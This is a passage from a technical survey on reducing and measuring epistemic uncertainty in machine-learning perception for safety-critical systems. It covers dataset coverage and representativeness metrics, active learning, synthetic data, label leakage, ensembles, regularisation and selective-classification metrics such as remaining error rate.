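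A second kind of coverage can help find such omissions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from de Gelder and colleagues. One is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the other is the share of the driving data that the catalogue of scenarios covers. If 3% of the recorded driving fits no scenario in the catalogue, the catalogue is incomplete, and the developers can look at those recordings to see what is missing.

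### Full cells in the wrong proportions

A dataset can contain every level of a feature but in proportions far from those found in operation. EASA therefore asks for both completeness, meaning that the data span the operational design domain (ODD), including combinations of its parameters, and representativeness, meaning that the data follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) assessed representativeness on 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters and left completeness to separate work.

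They divided each parameter's range into bins and compared the target share P of each bin with the observed share Q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the shares agree and grows when the data lack something the target includes. Data on the relative altitude of the two aircraft filled 89.65% of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04, about twice the paper's failure threshold of 0.5. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of equal altitude, while the target extended to 2,800 feet on either side. The time to closest approach in the same dataset filled every bin and had a divergence of 0.0002.

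Stefani and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves because EASA sets none. The targets came from expert assumptions, not flight records, so a failed comparison can mean that the target is unrealistic. A single empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so they give empty bins an arbitrary share of one in a million. This choice affects the result. An empty bin with a target share of 1% adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) ≈ 0.09 to the total, but it would add 0.16 if the arbitrary share were one in a billion.

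A standard chi-squared test doesn't solve this problem either, because its statistic grows with the number of rows, so it rejects almost any large dataset. Stefani and colleagues therefore also report Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ²/n), where n is the number of rows. At V = 0.01, a negligible deviation, χ² would be 1 for 10,000 rows but 197 for 1.97 million rows, well above the rejection threshold of 123 for 100 bins.

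The altitude data were rated "good" by V, which seems to contradict the divergence, but the published values do not fit the definition of V. For the distance between the aircraft, the paper gives V = 0.0212 and a divergence of 0.0236. With 100 equal bins, a V that small would mean a divergence below 0.001. An extra division by 99 (the number of bins minus one) under the square root would explain most of the gap. Undoing it raises the V for altitude from 0.168 to about 1.7, so the altitude data fail on both measures.

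Both measures also cover only one parameter at a time, so a dataset with the right shares of snow and night can still contain no snowy nights. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the ODD as a set of entities and characteristics with probabilities attached. Developers can compare the statistics of their data with this model, or sample descriptions of new images from it and collect or produce images that match.

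Completeness and representativeness also conflict, which is one of the main findings about data in EASA's *MLEAP*, a two-year study that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed in May 2024. A network learns rare cases properly only if developers overrepresent them in the dataset, which then no longer matches the operational profile. Suppose snow-covered stop signs make up one image in 1,000 on the road and one in 10 in the training set. Their odds are then 111 times higher in training (1:9 instead of 1:999). If a vague white shape on the road has a 1% probability of being such a sign, a network that learned the training distribution perfectly would output about 53%. Developers can correct for a known shift of this kind, but the correction requires an estimate of the operational profile.

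The consortium tested academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech. According to the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), they included measures based on entropy, on graphs and on which neurons the data activate. The results were sobering:

- The study identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and no tool isolated even a few of them.
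- Every method needed expert interpretation, and the experiments with speech data gave no helpful results.
- Two attempts to offset unbalanced data for a drone's collision-avoidance network brought no clear improvement on unseen inputs.

An objective measurement requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the data should represent, and nobody knows these for open roads. The consortium, whose views do not bind EASA, recommends using the ODD to set the requirements before collection, then using the trained network's behaviour to find where the dataset needs adjusting, as with the traffic cone.

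### Choosing which images to label

A fleet of cars can record far more images than annotators can label. Active learning uses the network's own uncertainty to choose among them:

1. Train an ensemble, or another model that gives several predictions, on the images labelled so far.
2. Compute a score for every image in the unlabelled pool.
3. Have annotators label the images with the highest scores.
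4. Add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The best-known score is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011. It measures how much information the label y of an image x would provide about the network's weights w:

$$a_{\mathrm{BALD}}(x) = I(y; w \mid x, D) \approx H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

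BALD ranks images by the mutual information from the entropy split. If every ensemble member outputs 50/50 for an illegible sign, the image scores zero, so annotators don't waste time on it. However, if developers label many images per round, the top hundred may be nearly identical frames of one sign. Later versions of BALD score a whole batch together to avoid this.

BALD treats all information about the weights as equally valuable. For example, there might be two hidden facts, J and K. J determines the label of a snow-covered stop sign, with 10% noise as in the earlier construction, and K determines the meaning of an unusual parking sign, without noise. The developer cares only about the stop signs.

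| Image to label | Fact it concerns | BALD score (nats) | Reduction in uncertainty about the next snow-covered stop sign (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual parking sign | K | 0.693 | 0 |
| Snow-covered stop sign | J | 0.368 | 0.222 |

BALD picks the parking sign because its label provides one full bit of information, even though that label doesn't reduce uncertainty about the stop signs. Young corrects this with the identity that an observation's value is the information it provides minus the information it would still provide to someone who already knew the target label. The parking sign's label would give that person just as much information, so its value is zero.

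A practical version already exists. Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed in 2023 to score an image by what its label would reveal about other labels:

$$a_{\mathrm{pred}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\star}\big[\, I(y; y_\star \mid x, x_\star, D)\,\big]$$

The average is over inputs x★ whose predictions matter. Young's value equals this score for a given target whenever the two labels are independent given the hidden facts, as they are in the table. The developer can use safety-relevant images as x★, and these don't need labels.

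Suppose a developer wants ten labelled images of snow-covered stop signs, which make up one in 1,000 images in the pool. Random selection needs 10,000 labels on average. If the pool also holds 50 kinds of unusual parking sign, each with its own hidden fact, BALD requests one label for each kind before it reaches the stop signs, so it needs 60 labels in total. The prediction-oriented score needs ten. Both scores need far fewer labels than random selection, mainly because they skip images that would teach the network nothing.

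These counts assume correct scores, but the scores from real estimators are far from correct. If all members of an ensemble misread snow-covered signs in the same way, they barely disagree, and neither score selects those signs. Measured gains are therefore mixed. The zero-one estimate did best in the active-learning tests of Hofman and colleagues, probably because it selects examples only where a label could change a decision. On the tabular data in the *probly* comparison, however, no uncertainty estimate beat a simple rule.

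Active learning also can't select examples that the pool doesn't contain, so it works best after the developers have used the list of uncovered combinations to widen the pool.

### Collected, altered, simulated and generated images

If the data lack a combination, developers can photograph it, alter existing images, render it in a simulator or produce it with an image generator. All four methods add images of the missing combination, but they draw on different knowledge.

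Of these choices, only targeted collection adds new observations of the road, so a winter recording trip to the mountains can remove mechanism-reducible uncertainty. It works only for conditions that the developers have identified, and the new recordings have to resemble those the system makes in use. *Towards Safer Cities* cautions that a different viewpoint can change the data enough that algorithms trained on passenger-car datasets transfer less well. Pictures of snow-covered signs from a pedestrian's phone may therefore help a car less than the same number of pictures taken from a car.

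Augmentation alters existing images in ways that should leave the label correct, such as darkening, blurring or slightly rotating them. This gives the network some of the developer's knowledge, for example that a stop sign remains a stop sign in dim light, which the network would otherwise have to infer from examples. Augmentation can help, but it adds no new observations, so its value depends on whether the developer's assumptions are correct. Mirroring an image is harmless for most stop signs, but it turns "keep left" into "keep right" without changing the label. Painting white patches over a summer photograph to simulate snow teaches the network the developer's beliefs about how snow sticks to signs, which may be wrong.

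A simulator adds knowledge of geometry, light and motion. It can produce rare combinations on demand, with exact labels and without danger to anyone. But someone has to choose the scenarios, so simulated data can still be unrepresentative. Stefani and colleagues analysed aircraft encounters that all came from a simulator, and the altitudes were still far from the target distribution.

The gap between simulated and real images limits how much uncertainty more rendering can remove. In the two-region example, suppose the simulator has its own version of J, which matches the real one with probability r. Unlimited simulated images would then reveal the simulator's J completely, but the real J would remain uncertain.

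| Data on snow-covered signs | Epistemic term (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.368 |
| Unlimited simulated images, r = 0.7 | 0.316 |
| Unlimited simulated images, r = 0.9 | 0.146 |
| Unlimited simulated images, r = 0.99 | 0.017 |
| One real labelled image | 0.146 |

With r = 0.9, a million rendered images are exactly as informative as one real label. The example is extreme because one label provides so much information about a single bit, but a floor on epistemic uncertainty remains for any simulator with a systematic error. The network's own estimates don't reveal this floor, because an ensemble trained on the rendered images as if they were real would agree on the simulator's J, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty would approach zero. In practice, developers can judge r only by comparing simulated and real images of the same conditions, so even a team that relies on simulation has to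 collect some targeted real data.

An image generator can pass on only what was in the images it was trained on. If developers trained it on their own summer images, its snow scenes add no new observations. If it was trained on pictures from the internet, it may well add real knowledge of snow, along with any bias in that collection. Labels are also less reliable than in a simulator, where the developer places a stop sign in the scene. A generator asked for a stop sign may draw something else, so a person needs to check the result.

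Simulated and generated images are better suited to finding a network's possible weaknesses than to showing that it works. If a network fails on rendered snow, the developers have a reason to photograph real snow and test the network on it. If it handles the real snow correctly, they have lost only the time spent collecting the photographs. Success on rendered snow is much weaker evidence of how the network will perform on real snow.

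### Label errors and leakage

Some faults in a dataset lower the apparent uncertainty without lowering the real uncertainty. Random labelling errors are the mildest of these faults, and more data make up for them. If annotators get one label in ten wrong at random, a label for a snow-covered sign agrees with J in 82% of cases instead of 90%. The factor in Young's upper limit then rises from 0.6 to 2√(0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 0.77, so the developer needs 20 labels instead of ten to get an equally low limit.

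Additional images do not make up for systematic labeling errors. If annotators follow a rule to label any sign without legible text as "other", every snow-covered stop sign gets the same wrong label. All members of an ensemble learn this error, and they disagree less with each additional image. If the same annotators label the test set, the network scores well despite the error. An independent record, such as a photograph of the same sign from the previous summer, can expose it.

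Leakage means that information from the test set reaches the training process. This happens easily in recordings from a car. A camera that takes ten images per second and passes a sign for three seconds produces 30 nearly identical pictures. If a developer assigns 80% of all images to training at random, a given test image will almost certainly have near-copies in the training set, since the chance that none of the other 29 pictures lands there is 0.2²⁹. The test then measures how well the network recognises signs it has already seen. The test set is also less varied than its size suggests, because 10,000 such images show only about 333 different signs. Splitting the data by sign, or by place and day, avoids both problems.

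MLEAP lists an inappropriate data split among the common development mistakes, and EASA's guidance separately requires the datasets to be sampled independently. Stefani and colleagues assume this independence for their encounters without testing it. Synthetic images can also cause leakage between the training and test sets. Developers who augment the data before splitting it put altered copies of training images into the test set, and a generator trained on the test images can reproduce parts of them in the training data.

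Collecting more data where a network fails is good practice, but it can gradually leak information from the test set into training. Suppose a team tests its network, finds errors in snow, collects more snow images and tests again on the same set. The team has then used the test set to choose its training data. After several rounds, the results on that set are too favourable, even though no test image entered the training set. The team can keep using the old set to find faults, but it needs fresh images from the ODD to measure the network's performance.

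## Which choices of model and training reduce epistemic uncertainty?

After developers collect and label their images, they choose a network and a way to train it. Some choices make the predictions more accurate in conditions with few training images. Others lower the estimated epistemic uncertainty but leave the predictions just as inaccurate or make them worse.

### A smaller estimate with a larger error

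Strong regularisation can have the second effect. Suppose a model corrects a camera's distance readings and has one weight for each weather condition. The right correction happens to be 2 m in both clear weather and snow, and the labels scatter around it with a variance of 4 m². The developer has 890 images in clear weather and 10 in snow, and trains with a ridge penalty of strength λ, which pulls every weight towards zero. For a condition with n images, the expected squared error of the learned correction is

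$$\underbrace{\frac{4n}{(n+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{2\lambda}{n+\lambda}\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

| λ | Variance, snow (m²) | Squared bias, snow (m²) | Error, snow (m²) | Error, clear (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.033 | 0.364 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.0049 |
| 90 | 0.004 | 3.240 | 3.244 | 0.0374 |

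A mild penalty helps a little, but between λ = 0 and λ = 90 the variance in snow falls by a factor of 100 while the error grows eightfold. Most epistemic estimates measure some part of the variance, so they would improve throughout this range. An ordinary test set could also fail to reveal the larger error in snow, because at λ = 10 the error in clear weather has hardly changed.

Jiménez and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared eight methods on their artificial curve, with 100 training points. The evidential network had the lowest epistemic variance (0.003) and the largest average bias (0.269). The Laplace approximation had the highest variance (4.2) but a smaller bias (0.133).

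### Narrowing the task and building in known structure

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) reduces how much the network has to learn. In the earlier table of six features with four levels each, excluding snow and unlit nights leaves 3 × 3 × 4⁴ = 2,304 of the 4,096 combinations. Collecting 10,000 new images then gives an average of 4.3 per combination instead of 2.4. The network learns nothing about snow this way, so the car still has to detect it in time.

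Developers can also limit what the network estimates. Valentin restricts the main example to an aircraft on a runway, where the network estimates only the aircraft's sideways offset from the centre line and its angle to that line. With so few outputs, developers can list what should affect them (the position of the camera) and what should not (such as the time of day or which runway it is).

Building known structure into a model lets each weight be estimated from more images. Suppose the distance model also has 40 images in fog, and we assume on physical grounds that fog and snow need the same correction. One shared weight can then be fitted to all 50 images, and without a penalty the variance in snow falls from 0.4 to 4/50 = 0.08 m². But if the right correction is 2 m in snow and only 1 m in fog, the shared weight settles around (10 × 2 + 40 × 1)/50 = 1.2 m. The expected squared error in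 snow is then 0.08 + 0.8² = 0.72 m², worse than the 0.4 m² with separate weights. The variance is 0.08 m² whether or not the assumption is true, so it can't be used to detect a false assumption.

Symmetries work the same way. For a network that advises pilots to climb or descend, an encounter from the left is the mirror image of one from the right, so each recorded encounter can be used twice, once as recorded and once mirrored. If the network also advised turns, right-of-way rules would break the symmetry.

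Physical limits are safer to impose. A car travelling at 20 m/s gets at most 2 m closer to a fixed sign in a tenth of a second. If the previous distance is reliable, the developer can clip the next estimate to the range this limit allows. Clipping to a range that contains the true distance never increases the error, even when the image is unlike anything in the training data.

### Simple models that people can inspect

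Another advantage of the distance model is that an engineer can read its weights. At λ = 90 the average snow weight is 0.2 m, and anyone who has measured the true correction on a test track would notice the error. Engineers can't check the weights of a deep network this way. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) contrasts deep networks with cars, whose batteries, motors and tyres have known roles, so engineers can understand a failure and add a backup. A network has no such meaningful parts, and an additional layer does not make it safer.

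A model simple enough for a person to read usually can't interpret camera images, so its approximation error would be large. For the runway, Valentin proposes a compromise in which a network first converts the image into a few meaningful variables and a linear model then computes the outputs from them. The developer trains the network on pairs of images that have the same values for some of these variables, which takes less labelling than giving every image its exact offset and angle.

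Valentin also specifies tests for the intermediate variables. A linear model should predict the true offset from exactly one of them, and none of them should help predict the time of day. If a variable fails the second test, the developers know that lighting may influence the estimated position, even if they have not yet seen an error. Valentin argues that this design is less prone to common failures. This is plausible for a task with two well-understood outputs, but the argument is much harder to extend to a street scene, where nobody can list all the relevant variables.

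### Larger networks

Jiménez and colleagues consider approximation error less important for deep networks, but *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) argues that it still matters in language models of practical size.

They tested 77 public language models and 98 small ones of their own on the same recent text. The loss fell with the number of parameters N roughly as

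$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-\eta}$$

where E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. For a calibrated model, the remainder L − E equals its average epistemic uncertainty. The models came close to meeting this condition, since recalibrating 45 public ones improved their loss by less than 0.34%. Disagreement between models of the same size also fell, but with a smaller exponent. In one family, Pythia, making the model ten times larger would reduce L − E by about 36% and disagreement by 27%. For the Qwen2.5 models the figures are 40% and 24%. Disagreement therefore understates the benefit of a larger model, the reverse of what happened with the ridge penalty. The percentages for L − E depend on an estimate of E, which nobody knows exactly.

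These models learned from enormous amounts of text, but with limited data a larger network can do worse. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained language models of 30 to 398 million parameters repeatedly on small collections of text. With an earlier recipe and 100 million tokens (word fragments), the lowest loss was 3.35 nats, at about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Using more computation for larger networks and further passes through the same text raised the predicted loss, because larger networks overfit sooner. Developers with a few hundred images of snow-covered signs are closer to this situation, although the experiments involved no images.

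### Pretraining on broad data

A pretrained network learns from a large general collection of data before the developer fine-tunes it on the task. Pretraining adds observations from another source, so it can reduce even mechanism-reducible uncertainty. For example, if the collection includes snow-covered objects, the network may have learned that snow hides colour but leaves outlines visible.

Broad pretraining doesn't make every input familiar. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested public language models on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs. Models of the same size disagreed more on this material than on ordinary text, sometimes several times as much. Larger models disagreed less, but disagreement fell faster with size in some subjects than in others. These results are for text, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a camera in winter.

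Pretraining can also lower the estimate without improving any prediction. Developers often fine-tune several copies of one pretrained network and treat them as an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what this does to disagreement by training small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. If the shared part is a fraction s of the whole, the ensemble loses about

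$$0.857\, s^{0.445}$$

of the disagreement that fully separate training would give. Copies that separate halfway lose about 63%, and the fitted curve gives 82% for copies that separate after nine tenths of the training. Adapters, which keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a small addition, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The copies agree more because they inherit the same early choices, including any errors.

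Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration for adapter ensembles in 2026. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the baseline was other copies of the same pretrained network, so the comparison doesn't show how much disagreement the shared pretraining had already removed.

Many pretrained networks are released without a list of their training data, so the developer can't count how often snow appears in the data, check the labels or know whether the data include the test images. To reduce the risk of testing on data the models had already seen, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web text from August 2026, which is too recent for most of the models to have seen. Vehicle developers can similarly test on photographs they take after the pretrained network's release. These photographs can show how well the network handles snow where they were taken, but not which other conditions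 the pretraining data lacked.

### What averaging an ensemble gains

Averaging several networks gives a better prediction, and comparing their outputs shows how much they disagree. For squared error, the error of the mean prediction equals the networks' average error minus the variance of their outputs. This identity is the basis of Hoarau's calibration test.

The five members from the earlier example output 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the sign is a stop sign, the correct output is 1, and their squared errors average 0.142. The squared error of their mean prediction, 0.7, is 0.3² = 0.09. The difference of 0.052 is the variance of the five outputs. If the sign is something else, the correct output is 0, the squared errors are 0.542 and 0.49, and the difference is again 0.052.

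The disagreement thus equals the part of the members' error that averaging removes. The remaining error comes from label noise and from mistakes that the members share, neither of which appears in the formula for disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a similar split for the logarithmic loss and call the two parts of epistemic uncertainty visible and invisible. The visible share grew with model size in all the model families they fitted, though the increase may be small depending on the value of E.

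Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained ensemble members to disagree more by penalizing similar predictions. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained from averaging them.

The first few members of an ensemble bring most of the gain. Baron and colleagues cite computer vision experiments by Lobacheva and colleagues (2020), in which the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly as 0.3/M^0.8, where M is the number of members. At that rate, five members remove about 72% of the loss that averaging can remove, and the next five only another 12%. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a paper on industrial image classification, cites earlier work showing that five members help significantly and that more than ten add little, although each one takes as much computation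 as the first.

### Does a single larger network do as well?

The computation needed for four networks could instead be used for one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar photographs. Both also improved on a single ResNet18 for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one.

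Abe and colleagues then found that ensembles had no extra advantage on unfamiliar images. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an ensemble's accuracy on unfamiliar images was about what one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

Disagreement between ensemble members also added less information than expected. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images overall, but when Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. On this evidence, disagreement is a poor way to tell whether the model lacks knowledge or the image is ambiguous.

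*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses simplified networks in which training changes only the last layer and there are more weights than training examples. It proves that, with little or no regularisation, the average of infinitely many such networks is the same, or nearly the same, as one infinitely wide network. The variance between ensemble members measures how far a network of limited width typically is from the infinitely wide one, and generally can't be interpreted as uncertainty due to missing data. In real networks, training also changes the earlier layers, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the same is true of them.

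More recent experiments with limited training text favour ensembles. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from their experiments to estimate the loss that single networks and ensembles would reach with unlimited computation. They estimated 3.43 for a regularised single network as its size grows, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks as members are added.

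Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li as an explanation. When any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, a network tends to learn only one, and separately trained networks may learn different ones. One network might recognise stop signs by their red colour and another by their octagonal outline. Both would do well in summer, but only the second would still work when snow covers the red.

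Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two and three language models with larger single models, matching either total parameters or training compute. Most ensembles did worse than the larger model on ordinary text, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Some ensembles did better than the larger model on specialised material. They also found that in the larger public models, disagreement between models was a better guide to epistemic error than the entropy of one model's output. But they measured that error against a still larger model, which misses mistakes that all the models make.

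The results differ largely because the amount of data differs. A larger network often does as well as an ensemble when it has plenty of data for its size. When data are scarce and training repeats them many times, a larger network overfits, whereas adding members to an ensemble usually reduces overfitting. Data on safety-relevant conditions are often this scarce, which favours ensembles, but the clearest evidence for this advantage comes from language models. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple and dependable way to improve a network, because training a single network to match them is not always straightforward.

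### Regularisation and augmentation during training

The best strength of regularisation depends on the network and the data. Baron and colleagues searched for the best weight decay λ* in 110 combinations of model size N, number of distinct tokens U and number of passes through the data R. They fitted the rule

$$\lambda^* \propto U^{-0.870}\, N^{0.398}\, R^{0.660}$$

Under this rule, a network four times as large needs about 1.7 times the weight decay, and one trained on ten times as much data needs about a seventh. With 10¹⁹ operations of compute, the tuned recipe lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 nats. With ten times that compute and more ensemble members, the loss fell below 3.20. In this case, regularisation reduced the measured error on new text.

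Networks in an ensemble need less regularisation than a network used alone. Kim and colleagues chose settings for the whole ensemble, with more passes through the data and less weight decay, and its estimated limit improved from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging removes part of the variance, so developers can let each member vary more in exchange for less bias. The numerical rules apply to the networks and optimiser in these experiments, so a developer of an image network would have to repeat the search.

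Augmentation during training has a similar effect to building a symmetry into the model, but the symmetry holds only approximately. If the developer randomly darkens daylight images, all members of an ensemble learn to give the same answer for the original and darkened versions. They will then agree more on dark images even if the artificial darkness doesn't resemble a real night, so only a test on real night images can show whether the training helped.

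### Losses that weight dangerous errors

An ordinary loss penalises a missed stop sign and a misread parking sign equally. Developers can multiply the loss on stop signs by a factor w, so that errors on them influence training more. With a logarithmic loss, this multiplies the network's output odds for a stop sign by w, just as overrepresenting stop signs in the training set would.

With w = 10 and a true probability of 0.1, the network should output 0.53. It will miss fewer stop signs and raise more false alarms. The weighting adds no knowledge in this case, because a developer could get the same result by keeping the ordinary loss and lowering the threshold for reporting a stop sign. Dividing the output's odds by w gives the true odds, which can be converted back to the true probability.

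Weighting dangerous signs more heavily can have more effect when the network is too small or too strongly regularised to fit all the training data, because training then gives up accuracy on harmless signs to gain some on dangerous ones. This trade-off does not arise in a large network that already fits every training label exactly.

Large weights on rare images also make training noisier. Suppose 990 ordinary images have a weight of 1 and ten images of snow-covered stop signs have a weight of 100. A weighted average over all 1,000 is about as noisy as a plain average over

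$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1990^2}{100{,}990} \approx 39$$

images. The ten photographs now have more influence, including any accidental details they share, such as the same road in the background.

### Testing whether a choice worked

The usual test is an ablation, in which developers train the network with and without the choice and keep everything else the same. They have to train each version with several random seeds, because starting weights and data order alone can change the result. For example, five runs of each version might produce the following numbers of errors on a fresh test set of 200 snow-covered signs.

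| Version | Signs misread in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 41, 52, 38, 47, 45 | 44.6 |
| With pretraining | 30, 36, 41, 28, 35 | 34.0 |

The average improvement is 10.6 signs, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 18. A developer who had trained each version only once could have seen 38 errors without pretraining and 41 with it, and rejected a useful choice. In a general test set of 10,000 signs that included these 200, the average improvement would change total accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so the snow-covered signs need a separate result.

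When developers compare versions of a network and keep everything else the same, they should still tune the strength of regularisation separately for each version, using images outside the test set. The best weight decay changes with the size of the network, so a fixed value can favour one of the versions.

Repeating an experiment with ensembles takes a lot of compute. Abe and colleagues trained five networks of each type and formed five ensembles of four by leaving out one network at a time. Any two of these ensembles share three members, so their results vary less than those of ensembles with no shared members would.

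Training with several seeds also doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular training images. Jiménez and colleagues split one large training set into 100 separate parts of 12,067 examples and trained five networks on each. This shows how much results vary between training sets, but each network learns from only 1% of the data. Splitting the data also can't add a condition that the full dataset lacks.

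If developers have no images of a particular combination of conditions, they can imitate the problem using combinations they do have. Valentin suggests withholding random combinations of features from training and testing the network on them. For example, a team could remove all its images of partly covered signs in fog, train both versions and compare their errors on the removed images. It would then return those images to the training set for the final network. This test measures how well each version handles new combinations of known conditions, which is easier than handling a condition that was absent from training.

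Developers should record the epistemic estimate next to the number of errors. If a choice of model or training halves disagreement on snow-covered signs but the network still misreads 45 of 200, that choice has reduced only the estimate.

| Choice | Source of uncertainty it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower task or ODD | Distributional uncertainty, and data uncertainty if the same budget covers fewer conditions | The function is available less often, and the system must detect the boundary |
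| Built-in symmetries and physical limits | Data uncertainty | Bias where the assumption is false |
| Simpler, inspectable model | Data and procedural uncertainty; people can also spot some biases | Larger approximation error |
| Larger network | Approximation error | More computation, and overfitting when data are scarce |
| Pretraining on broad data | Data uncertainty, and distributional uncertainty if the broad data include the missing condition | Dependence on data the developer may be unable to inspect, and less disagreement between fine-tuned copies |
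| Averaging an ensemble | Procedural uncertainty | Computation and memory grow with every member |
| Regularisation | Data and procedural uncertainty | Estimation bias, worst in rare conditions, and a new search for the best strength after each change |
| Augmentation during training | Data uncertainty, and distributional uncertainty if the alterations are realistic | Longer training, and bias where they are not |
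| Safety-weighted loss | None directly; it shifts errors away from dangerous mistakes | More false alarms, noisier training and outputs that need correcting |

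## Which metrics show the errors that matter for safety?

The true epistemic uncertainty is unknown, but developers can count the errors a network makes when its estimated uncertainty is low. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), a literature review, suggests judging uncertainty estimates by how much they improve safety in use. Confident errors matter most, because when confidence is low the car can switch to a fallback, a safe behaviour such as slowing down.

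### Four outcomes on a test set

The developer sets a confidence threshold and treats every output above it as certain. Each labelled test image then has one of four outcomes. Suppose two traffic-sign networks produce these results on the same 10,000 images.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Certain and wrong | 120 | 30 |
| Uncertain and correct | 200 | 500 |
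| Uncertain and wrong | 180 | 470 |

Two rates describe the outputs that the car will act on:

$$\text{remaining error rate} = \frac{\text{certain and wrong}}{\text{all images}} \qquad \text{remaining accuracy rate} = \frac{\text{certain and correct}}{\text{all images}}$$

Their sum is the acceptance rate, the share of images on which the car uses the network's output. The selective risk is the share of errors among these accepted outputs:

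$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{certain and wrong}}{\text{certain and wrong} + \text{certain and correct}}$$

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |
| Remaining error rate | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 95% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Selective risk | 1.25% | 0.33% |

Model A is more accurate than model B, with 300 misread signs against 500. But B is uncertain about 470 of its errors and A about only 180, so B passes on 30 errors and A passes on 120. However, a car with model B has to use its fallback on 970 images instead of 380, and frequent slowing down can become a hazard for the traffic behind.

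The comparison holds only at these two thresholds. If the developer raised A's threshold until 30 confident errors remained, A would be the better choice as long as it kept more than 9,000 of its 9,500 confident correct outputs.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the remaining error rate "generalized risk" and explains when to use it instead of selective risk. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted wants to know the selective risk. Someone responsible for every scan entering the system needs the generalized risk, because it also covers scans that the system may reject.

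The remaining error rate and the selective risk can differ widely. A network that accepts only 100 of 10,000 images and misclassifies 30 of them has a remaining error rate of 0.3%, the same as model B, but a selective risk of 30%. Developers should therefore report the acceptance rate with either metric.

Some industrial requirements already specify a remaining error rate. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory where a network inspects products and passes uncertain cases to a person. The requirement is that fewer than one product in 10,000 leaves the plant with a defect. For a car, the permitted rate has to come from a hazard analysis.

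Both metrics count every error equally, but they can be changed to give some errors more weight. The formula for selective risk in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) allows any loss in place of the error count, so a missed stop sign can count for more than a misread parking sign.

### The Fraunhofer benchmark

The names "remaining error rate" and "remaining accuracy rate" come from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, where Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, compared five sources of confidence:

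- the ordinary softmax score
- Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes per image
- a deep ensemble of seven networks
- an evidential network
- learned confidence, a method in which the network has a second output, c, between 0 and 1.

With learned confidence, the network can ask for hints during training. If p is its softmax output and y is the correct answer, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, training uses a mixture of the two and charges for the hint:

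$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y, \qquad L = -\sum_i y_i \ln p'_i \;-\; \lambda \ln c$$

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2. Without a hint (c = 1), the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. With c = 0.5, the mixture gives the correct class 0.6, and the loss falls to 1.20, which is 0.51 plus a penalty of 0.69 if λ = 1. If the network already gives the correct class 0.95, the same hint raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.72. Training thus encourages a low c on images that the network tends to get wrong.

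Henne and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and 43 classes of German traffic signs. They varied the threshold in steps of 0.005 and plotted the remaining accuracy rate against the remaining error rate. The deep ensemble gave the best results on all three datasets.

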